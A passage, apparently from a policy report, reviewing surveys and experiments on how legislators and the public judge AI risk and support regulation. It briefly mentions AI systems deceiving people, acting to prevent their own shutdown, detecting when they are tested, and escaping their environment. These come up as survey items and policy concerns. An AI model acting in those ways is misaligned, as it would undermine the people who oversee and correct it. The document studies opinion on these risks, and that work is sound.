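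Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message and stories raised it by 34%, too small a gap to call either one better. These are relative increases, so if 30 offices in 1,000 had responded to the control message, about 38 would have responded to expert information and 40 to a story. Schiff and Schiff (2024) report that ethics drew as much interest as competition in both parties.

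Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more with the emails, so emails may do least for legislators with the fewest other sources of information. But offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive than those in states that had. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release and measured attention, not opinion. The emails were not about extinction or loss of control, and an aide may have done the clicking rather than the legislator.

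Research on other subjects gives some idea of what to expect with AI risk. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* takes its title from the main result of five randomised trials by the university's researchers. Each trial sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use to state and federal policymakers. The recipients were legislators already known for their interest in the subject, so they probably needed less persuading to open the emails.

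Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented local and state policymakers with expert findings on policy debates unrelated to AI. The policymakers shifted their views towards the evidence even when it was awkward for their own party. This is encouraging for anyone who briefs legislators, but Lee used findings on which experts already agreed. Experts still disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, so a legislator willing to follow the evidence also has to decide which experts to believe.

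## From perceived risk to support for regulation

A legislator who decides that the worried experts are right may still vote against a law. To support one, they also have to believe that the harm would be large enough to justify the law, that companies won't prevent the harm by themselves, that the government can, and that acting now has fewer downsides than waiting.

### What else a legislator has to believe

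Most of these beliefs fit into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. A rule is worth having if:

chance of the harm without the rule × size of the harm × share of the risk that the rule removes > cost of the rule

Policymakers who all take AI risk seriously can still disagree about whether to support a rule. In an invented example, a legislator sees a 2% chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and thinks a proposed rule costing $3 billion would remove a quarter of that risk. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the rule is worth $5 billion and the legislator should support it. A colleague who sees the same danger but has no faith in the regulator might think the rule would remove only 5% of the risk. The rule would then be worth $1 billion, and the colleague should oppose it. A third legislator, who expects companies to deal with half the danger voluntarily, would put the chance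 of disaster at 1%. If the rule removed a quarter of that remaining risk, it would be worth $2.5 billion, so this legislator should also oppose it.

The calculation leaves out timing, but policymakers also face the evidence dilemma of whether to act now or wait for better evidence. Waiting is reasonable if the likely harms are mistakes that people can correct, but it is much harder to defend if the harm is a permanent loss of control.

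Few legislators do sums like these, and some have other options in mind, such as Senator Hawley's proposal to let people sue.

### Risk and trust among American adults

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these links using a survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023. The sample matched the census on age, gender, region, race, education and income.

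People answered most questions by rating a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Perceived risk was the average rating of four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. People agreed least with the statement about extinction (3.86 on average) and most with the one about future generations (5.07).

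Bullock and colleagues measured support for two kinds of policy. The first would slow AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. The second would ban AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

They also measured trust in companies, government and the technology itself. They asked whether people trusted companies, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether creators could control all current and future versions of an AI. They asked one question about trust in government and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The questions about the technology covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

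The table shows how strongly each belief was associated with support, holding the other beliefs constant. The estimates also adjust for age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
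| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The units are standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. For perceived risk, one standard deviation was 1.62 points on the seven-point scale. Someone who scored that much higher on risk would typically score about 0.76 points higher on support for slowing AI. A difference of one standard deviation in trust in government was associated with only about 0.25 points more support.

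Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support. The full model accounts for 46% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 46% for bans. Without perceived risk, those figures fall to 28% and 20%.

Trust in AI companies seems to reduce support for bans partly by lowering perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the companies were less likely to support bans, but this link disappeared once they added perceived risk to their model.

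The result for trust in government is less robust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the plain question about trust, the coefficient fell to 0.08 for both policies. Before any adjustment, people who trusted government more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), probably because some people are more trusting in general. Those who trusted government also tended to trust AI companies (0.68) and to see less risk (−0.31). A government that became more popular might therefore not find more support for regulating AI. Support may depend more on the narrower belief that government has the power to regulate it.

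All these answers came from one questionnaire, so they cannot show that perceived risk causes support for regulation. Someone who dislikes AI companies for reasons unrelated to risk might endorse every statement against AI. Some people also agree with any survey statement, which would make risk and support look more closely linked than they are. This tendency can't fully explain the link, because people who saw more risk were less likely to agree that they trusted chatbots and robots.

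The model also adds the beliefs together, whereas the cost-benefit calculation multiplies them. Under that calculation, anyone who thinks government is powerless should see no point in regulation, however dangerous AI is. Bullock and colleagues did not test whether perceived risk has less effect on such people's support for regulation. Their measure of risk also combines extinction with personal harm, so it cannot show which worry is associated with support for a ban.

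A larger and more recent survey supports the finding on risk but not the findings on trust. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity were more likely to agree that it "requires regulation". Trust in government and trust in technology firms made no clear difference. However, their question was vaguer, since a person can agree that AI requires regulation without picturing their own government doing it.

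Neither survey was of policymakers, but Lundgren and Tallberg looked separately at highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, who probably resemble legislators more than the average respondent does. This group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else, and was keener than others on having governments, not technology firms, write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that legislators who see a risk will support regulation as readily as the public does.

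### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence for now, published the survey. Respondents described their own knowledge of AI, then took a test on what AI can already do. On the test, 24% got at least 12 of 16 answers right, and 15% got seven or fewer.

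High scorers wanted stricter rules. The survey described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Among high scorers, 71% thought that people should either never develop it or develop it only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe, compared with 58% of middling scorers and 45% of low scorers. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, the 26-point gap between them is far too large to be due to chance.

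High scorers took both the benefits and the dangers of AI more seriously than low scorers did, and most of them favored caution on balance. They were more likely to think that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91% vs. 68%) and that possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79% vs. 48%).

People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were no stricter than others. If anything, they resembled the low scorers, with 46% supporting unrestricted development compared with 39% of low scorers. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported it. Yet the most popular approach among self-described experts was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, so some of them must have supported both.

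Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge were a poor guide to their test scores. Among high scorers, 80% called their knowledge only basic or working. People may judge themselves against their friends, or mistake skill with a chatbot for knowledge of what AI systems can do. Some respondents may also have rushed through the survey. Anyone who always picked the most enthusiastic answer would claim to be an expert, support incompatible policies and fail the test.

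Surveys of officials have mostly measured whether they feel informed. More MPs could report feeling informed without more of them wanting to regulate AI.

But the test is flawed because it partly measures fear of AI. To get full marks, respondents had to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and somebody who was already afraid of AI would be more likely to guess these answers. Fewer than half got the question on deception right, and fewer still the one on shutdown. Bryson Gillette could check how much this matters by leaving those two questions out of the score.

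Lundgren and Tallberg's test avoids this problem. They asked three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. People who got all three right were more supportive of regulation, even after adjustment for education and income. This makes the link between knowledge and support more likely to be real. It does not show that understanding the alignment problem explains the link, since a person can know the name of an AI company without having heard of alignment.

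### Different theories of the same change

Officials who agree that AI will transform the economy can still want different policies if they disagree about how. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The researchers asked both groups how AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers, to identify the theories behind the answers.

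Politicians most often thought that technology complements workers by making them more productive. Citizens were more likely to think that it replaces workers. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a related survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that a significant part of the public expects AI both to harm consumers and to replace workers.

Policy preferences followed these theories. The Canadian politicians favoured long-term responses, while citizens preferred protection against short-term harm. A long-term response might be better schools, and short-term protection might be income support for people who lose their jobs. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the two groups' backgrounds.

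Politicians in places with high exposure to earlier automation were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits, so local experience seems to matter too. They may have watched factories shed workers and drawn conclusions about AI. But places that lost jobs to machines may also elect more sceptical politicians, and a one-time survey can't separate these explanations.

The Canadian study is about jobs, not loss of control, and municipal councillors do not regulate frontier AI. It is still some of the best evidence on how politicians' beliefs about AI relate to the policies they want. It also suggests that asking politicians whether they are worried about AI is not enough to learn which policies they would support. Two councillors could both say yes and still disagree about whether their town needs a training college or an emergency fund.

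### How much risk is acceptable

Officials can agree on the size of a risk but disagree on whether to accept it. A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that a person or society will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces such thresholds to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems and notes that governments have not yet agreed on one for AI.

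The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked 111 American national security specialists to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked them for the highest chance of catastrophe that society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set this limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one.

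IST's press release reports that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, but it doesn't mention that only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, nine chose the same range and 22 chose a lower one. The 61% includes the nine, but some of them may have thought the risk acceptable, since someone who estimates 2% and tolerates 4% could have ticked "1% to under 5%" for both questions.

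Of those who answered both questions, 45% clearly thought the risk already exceeded what the benefits of AI leadership could justify. That is a large share for people in this line of work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents held this view, but their figures do not support that claim.

The limit officials set on acceptable risk matters as much as their estimate of the risk. Suppose two officials both put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5%, but the cautious one tolerates 1% and the bold one tolerates 10%. The risk is five times the cautious official's limit but half the bold one's. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a 5% chance amounts to 500,000 expected deaths, while the cautious official would accept 100,000 and the bold one a million. Another briefing on how likely the catastrophe is would not resolve their disagreement, since they already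 agree on the probability.

Suppose a proposed rule would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. The cautious official would still find the remaining risk unacceptable. The bold one might call the rule unnecessary, but that would be a mistake if the rule were cheap, because it would save an expected 250,000 lives. A threshold helps an official decide when an activity is too dangerous to continue, but deciding which precautions are worth taking requires comparing their costs and benefits, even when the total risk is tolerable.

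Someone can also think the risk is too high without supporting an American halt. IST asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, and other countries are also building AI that could cause one. An official might estimate the risk at 5%, tolerate only 1%, and still believe stopping American companies would leave most of the danger in place. That official would have more reason to want an international agreement.

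Respondents were also divided on how to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, with 32% favouring safety, 29% favouring speed and 38% choosing a balanced approach. The 61% is compatible with this split because it represents only 34 people, or 31% of the full sample, and they could be largely the same people who favoured safety. IST has not published how far the two groups overlap.

### Support for rules in private and in public

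In the cybersecurity part of the survey, which 42 people answered, IST asked which regulatory approach would be most effective against AI cyber risks. Its press release says that 93% favoured "mandatory regulations". The full report says that 93% endorsed "some form of standard", and breaks them down as follows:

- 36% chose federal baselines combined with rules for each sector
- 31% chose standards for each sector
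- 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors

Only the last option is explicitly mandatory, and about 11 people chose it. Others may also have had binding rules in mind, but the published wording doesn't make this clear. The question also asked people to pick the most effective kind of regulation, which is easier than saying the country needs more of it. The result is good evidence that very few of these specialists think regulation is useless against AI cyber risks, but weaker evidence that they support any particular law. It does not cover risks outside cybersecurity.

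IST says this anonymous consensus "has not translated into broad public calls" for regulation, though it did not count how many respondents had spoken out. Some may be silent because of their jobs, since serving officials usually can't campaign for legislation and former officials may work for companies that oppose it. These specialists also disagree on what the rules should be, so they have no single proposal to support.

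Doubts about government may also keep some policymakers from supporting regulation. When IST asked all its respondents about the biggest gaps in American defences against AI threats, 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. In written comments, several said that the government cannot test AI systems independently. This leads some officials to favour building up a regulator and others to doubt that regulation would work.

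### Whether understanding is enough

In the two knowledge tests, people who knew more about AI were more likely to want rules for it. This is some support for campaigners' common assumption that officials who understood the risks of AI would support regulating it. But neither test was given to officials, and neither survey was designed to test whether teaching people about AI changes their views. As with Field's specialists, people may have learned about AI because they were already worried.

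Among policymakers, knowledge about AI more often comes without support for regulation. Most of the Republicans in Congress who appear to take AGI seriously want to build it before China does. More than 93% of IST's respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, but fewer than a third favoured safety over speed. The pattern for general education is also mixed. Hatz and colleagues found that better-educated local officials in the United States worried more about surveillance but less about AI making a great-power war more likely, and were more hopeful about transport.

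Changing people's opinions may not lead them to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to mobilise politically and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. A legislator could therefore hear from fewer voters even as voters become more favourable to regulation.

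A good briefing can raise an official's estimate of the danger. It is less likely to change how much danger they will tolerate, whether they trust a regulator, or what they expect China to do. It might even make a particular bill look worse. An official who learns that AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested has a new reason both to fear the models and to doubt a law that relies on testing. That official might want a stronger law, such as a limit on the models' capabilities, or might conclude that no law would work.

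## What the public thinks, and how well officials read it

More Americans feel negative than positive about AI, and large majorities want rules for the companies that build it. Polls may measure whether people have heard of AI, whether it worries them, whether they think it could cause human extinction, or whether it affects how they vote, and legislators should draw different conclusions from each.

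### Awareness and worry since 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, provide an American baseline from a survey of 2,000 adults conducted through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018. Respondents first read a short definition of AI and five examples drawn at random from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. Afterward, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The useful-sounding examples probably raised support, but AI was also much less contentious in 2018.

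Even so, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both require "careful management". Majority support for some kind of oversight therefore predates ChatGPT, although the statement was mild and few people would argue against it.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 95% had heard at least a little about AI, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. But awareness of AI is a poor guide to understanding it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored well on a knowledge test wanted stricter rules, but self-described experts did not.

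The best evidence on worry comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has repeatedly asked people since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
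| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew Research Center's figures show that Americans have become more concerned about AI, but nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. Concern then stayed level for three years while AI improved enormously. Support for regulation among the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues also jumped between 2022 and 2023, so officials and the public may have been reacting to the same thing.

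A flat trend in Pew's results doesn't prove that people stopped becoming more worried, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Specific fears have grown. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

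Pew's latest survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's warning in September. Quinnipiac University polled Americans before and after both events. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The events may have frightened some people, but they did not make many more people pessimistic about AI.

The larger reversal in public opinion happened earlier. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University in which 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people live and work over the next ten years, and 23% expected a negative one. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, only 34% were optimistic. Neither survey offered a middle answer. The questions were not identical, but phrasing is unlikely to explain a 43-point difference.

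The parties have also switched positions on AI. In 2018 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing it, even after Zhang and Dafoe adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49% of Republicans.

Other polls show a wider partisan gap. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". A week later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too quickly. The summer's events may have divided the parties, or these questions may bring out a difference that Pew's does not.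 A congressional aide who read only one of these surveys could think the issue barely partisan, as in Pew's, or sharply partisan, as in YouGov's.

### One pair of polls

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys from 2026 that chose their respondents at random, and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the most recent, which Ipsos carried out for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October, 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

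But the gap between pessimists and optimists varied widely with the question. In Pew's June survey, 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned, while in Quinnipiac's March survey 34% expected more good than harm. The negative shares were almost equal, at 52% and 55%, so pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. A campaigner and an AI company could each accurately quote a very different ratio to a senator.

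Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Without it, about two-thirds of them would have had to choose the optimistic answer for Pew's result to match the 34% in Quinnipiac's poll. This is possible, but the questions also differ in substance. A nurse who likes using a chatbot but fears for her children's jobs might be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm in her own daily life.

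Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether people read that AI, robots or both need careful management, and found no clear difference in answers between the wordings.

How pollsters recruit people can matter as much as what they ask. Roser excluded surveys of volunteers who sign up online. In one that Roser cites, a fifth of young American adults called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew repeated the question with a panel recruited at random. Careless or joking answers distort a result most when few people really hold the opinion. YouGov also relies on volunteers, though it weights their answers to match the population, so its small percentages deserve more suspicion than its large ones.

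### Worry about extinction and belief in it

Zhang and Dafoe asked people in 2018 about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Twelve percent of respondents thought the result would be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction, and another 22% thought it would be bad on balance. About a quarter expected it to be good. In the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, respondents slightly disagreed, on average, with a statement that AI is likely to cause extinction.

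Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The 2018 and 2026 questions differed, so the results don't show that belief in extinction rose from 12% to 73%. The 2018 question was about what people expected to happen, and the 2026 question was about how they felt about something that could happen. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance of extinction could still reasonably tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned.

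Roser summarises the 73% as the share who "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. This is defensible if any risk above zero counts, but a legislator could easily read it to mean that three-quarters of voters expect a catastrophe. Asking people for a probability would measure belief better, though the muddled forecasts from some national security specialists suggest that many people would find that hard.

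In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. National security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology had the same priorities.

Fear of extinction may not change what people want from government. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe gave some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity, then asked about investment in military AI and cooperation with China. The message made no detectable difference to their answers, though the threat probably seemed much further off then.

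### What people think of the developers

Americans used to trust technology companies with AI more than their own government. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop and manage AI in the public's interest. University researchers and the armed forces ranked highest, and about half of respondents expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in them. Technology companies other than Facebook ranked below them but above the federal and state governments.

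In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Of all respondents, 45% had none and 3% had a lot. In another 2026 Quinnipiac question, just 5% said AI development was led by people who represent their interests. These figures are bad for an industry that asks legislators to rely on its good intentions, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison, since few people would say that oil executives or members of Congress represent their interests. The 2018 and 2026 questions don't form a trend, because people may trust a company's products and distrust its chief executive.

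British voters appear at least as wary. On 16 and 17 January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, reported these results:

- 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release
- 75% wanted laws to prohibit AI that can escape its environment
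- 63% agreed with prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful
- 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans
- 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when they discuss regulation

At least 27% of respondents supported the proof requirement but not the ban on smarter-than-human AI. They may see a clear difference between the two, and the policies are quite different if "prove" means passing a set of tests, as it does for medicines. But a law that demanded literal proof could keep very powerful systems off the market for years, because developers say that nobody yet knows how to make them dependably safe. Some supporters of the requirement might not expect it to come so close to a ban.

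Quinnipiac's question on regulation was tougher because it mentioned a drawback. The poll found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac had no campaign to promote, which makes this stronger evidence than the British poll. However, most respondents may have seen slower development as another benefit of the rule. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of the 2,140 adults in AP-NORC's September survey thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. A question that mentioned higher prices or China taking the lead in AI would test support for regulation better.

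### What voters care about most

In AP-NORC's September survey, about eight in ten Americans, including large majorities of both parties, said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim of the government's approach to AI. But respondents were judging aims within AI policy, and someone who ranks human control first among those aims may still consider AI policy much less important than other issues.

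When pollsters asked voters about a range of issues, living costs came first. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported Pew's finding that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote in November's congressional elections. Later in October, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about eight in ten registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war with Iran. On the eve of the election, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described another AP-NORC result in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

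Voters do care about AI when it affects their own area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Exit polls in November found that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Opposing a data center is different from choosing a candidate because of it, but strong opposition to a building on a known site is the kind of opinion that brings people to local meetings.

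This opposition may have nothing to do with loss of control. A resident may object to the noise or fear a higher electricity bill, and a legislator can satisfy that resident with a planning rule that doesn't affect the models inside the building. AI safety campaigners may gain allies from the dispute, but they can't assume those allies share their aims.

### How officials learn what voters think

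National polls give legislators little information about opinion in their own districts. AP-NORC's poll had 2,140 respondents, or about five for each of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. Members usually have to guess what their constituents think about AI.

American politicians have misjudged public opinion on other subjects. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 state politicians in 2012 and 2014 about nine issues, none of which was AI. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans did so by more.

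Pereira, a political scientist, traces such mistakes to two sources. The first is unequal contact. Politicians hear more from some groups than from others and take those groups' views as typical. The second is projection, in which politicians assume that voters share their own opinions. Broockman and Skovron's evidence fits the first explanation, since Republicans were especially likely to contact their legislators. Pereira's account isn't about AI either.

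Both mechanisms could easily apply to AI. A member of Congress who asks specialists about AI will hear from people far more hopeful about it than the electorate. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, according to The Next Web (2026). Company lobbyists are presumably more hopeful still. Campaigns can skew what officials hear the other way, as when constituents wrote to British parliamentarians about superintelligence during the ControlAI campaign. An MP who receives 40 such emails can't tell from them whether the other 70,000 or so voters in the constituency agree.

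Projection would probably lead politicians to overestimate public support for AI. Legislators tend to be educated and well paid, and in 2018 such people were much more likely than others to support developing AI. Zhang and Dafoe found support among 57% of college graduates, compared with 29% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Among people with household incomes above $100,000, 59% were supportive, compared with 33% of those with incomes below $30,000. Canadian local politicians were more hopeful than their constituents about AI's effect on workers, but the survey does not show whether they knew about the difference.

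It is less clear in which direction the conservative error would skew politicians' estimates of public opinion on AI. If they think voters are more hostile to regulation than voters really are, they will underestimate support for AI rules. But politicians made that error on issues where the left and right had settled positions. Positions on AI have not settled in the same way, since Democrats went from supporting AI more than Republicans did to criticizing it more within eight years.

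British politicians could misjudge support for AI regulation if they assume that right-wing voters oppose it. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) compared the most left-wing third of its British respondents with the most right-wing third. People on the right were more likely to think that the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns, especially when the police use it for facial recognition or officials use it to decide who qualifies for welfare. Yet they supported regulation just as much as people on the left.

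The same study shows how much people's opinion of AI depends on what it is used for. On average, they saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI that checks scans for signs of cancer, but more cause for concern than benefit in driverless cars and mental health chatbots. If an MP asks constituents about "AI" in general, their answers may depend on which of these uses they last read about.

An April 2026 Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff is the closest thing to a test of how well officials read voters on AI. Staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to Americans in the November elections. Only 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed. The published table has at least one error, since its overall figure for crime is higher than the figure for either party, but the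 gap between 6% and 93% is too wide for an error of that size to matter.

The staff appear to have been right, since voters that autumn put living costs first and AI well behind. If Congress has been slow to regulate AI, this is evidence that the cause was not staff failing to notice how much voters cared. Staff might still have misjudged what voters wanted. Nobody asked them what share of Americans supports independent safety standards, so we don't know whether they would have guessed 40% or 90%. A pollster could find out cheaply by asking staff to predict the public's answer to Quinnipiac's question.

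### Who answers a public consultation

Governments also invite the public to comment on proposed policies. Researchers at George Washington University studied public consultations on AI in 2025 and found that fewer than 1% of citizens had taken part.

The main problem with consultations is that people choose whether to reply. The number of replies matters less, because even a small share of a large country can be a lot of people. Imagine a country with a million adults, of whom 80% support an AI rule and 20% oppose it. If one supporter in 500 and one opponent in 50 reply to the consultation, the government will receive 1,600 replies in favour and 4,000 against, so 71% of replies will oppose a rule that 80% of adults support. A poll of 1,000 adults chosen at random would usually come within three points of the true level of support.

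These numbers are invented. A campaign group could produce the opposite distortion by giving its members a letter to copy. More publicity would not necessarily correct either distortion, because if it doubled the replies from both sides, officials would still see the same 71%.

Consultations also serve to collect information that officials lack. A company's engineer may know that a testing requirement is impossible to meet as drafted, and one reply explaining this can be more useful than many letters of support. Low turnout does little harm to that purpose, but it does harm if a minister treats the number of replies as a measure of public opinion.

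### Why a large majority may not move a legislator

A legislator who knows that 86% of voters support safety standards for AI may still have little reason to act, because opponents may be more likely than supporters to change their vote over the issue. In a district of 100,000 voters that matched Quinnipiac's results, 86,000 would support the standards and 9,000 would oppose them. If 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents would change their vote over the issue, backing the standards would gain the legislator 860 votes and lose 900.

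These rates are also invented, and they may overstate the opposition. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans called guardrails for AI "very important" and only 4% called them "not important at all", so there is little sign of an angry minority among ordinary voters. Intense opposition is more likely to come from companies and donors. Still, the example shows why a legislator would want to know how many people will vote based on an issue before asking how many agree.

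Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to reward. In AP-NORC's survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. Pew Research Center found in July 2026 that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Party strategists could see this as an opportunity, since the first party to act might win over some undecided voters. They could also conclude that AI won't decide many seats and advertise on issues such as grocery prices instead.

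Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans but trust the government less to regulate it. Pew found in March 2025, as The Next Web reported, that 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Many Democratic voters therefore want protection from AI but doubt that the government would provide it. Some of that doubt may be about a Republican president, and may fade under a Democratic one.

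Broad majorities can also split when a proposal becomes specific. In September, Quinnipiac offered Americans four options, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans likewise wanted to slow development but not stop it. The two Quinnipiac answers add up to 77% for restraint, but a legislator drafting a bill has to choose between a halt and a slowdown, which could mean anything from a month's testing to a cap on computing power. Each version will please some of the 77% and disappoint others, and the poll doesn't show how many.

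## How views in Washington changed from 2023 to 2026

American public concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off. The most visible change in Washington came in September 2026, when dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of a warning from a departing Anthropic researcher. They had been hearing similar warnings since 2023. A politician who suddenly calls for action may have learned something new, become more worried, or only become willing to say what they already thought.

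### Closed meetings in 2023

In the summer of 2023, after Altman's Senate testimony, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, arranged private briefings on AI for all senators, including a classified one. From September to December he held nine "AI Insight Forums", to which he invited the heads of the largest technology companies, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. One of the last forums was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, so senators could hear the case for extinction risk there.

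The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* recalls that, at Schumer's forums, technology executives were in the room and were asked which rules they could accept. No law on frontier AI followed. Schumer kept reporters out, although the article suggests that senators performed for cameras there. There is no public record of the discussion, so the forums show what senators had a chance to learn but very little about what they believed afterwards.

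### The House China committee in 2025

In late June 2025, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, told a witness that his testimony "makes clear" that artificial superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

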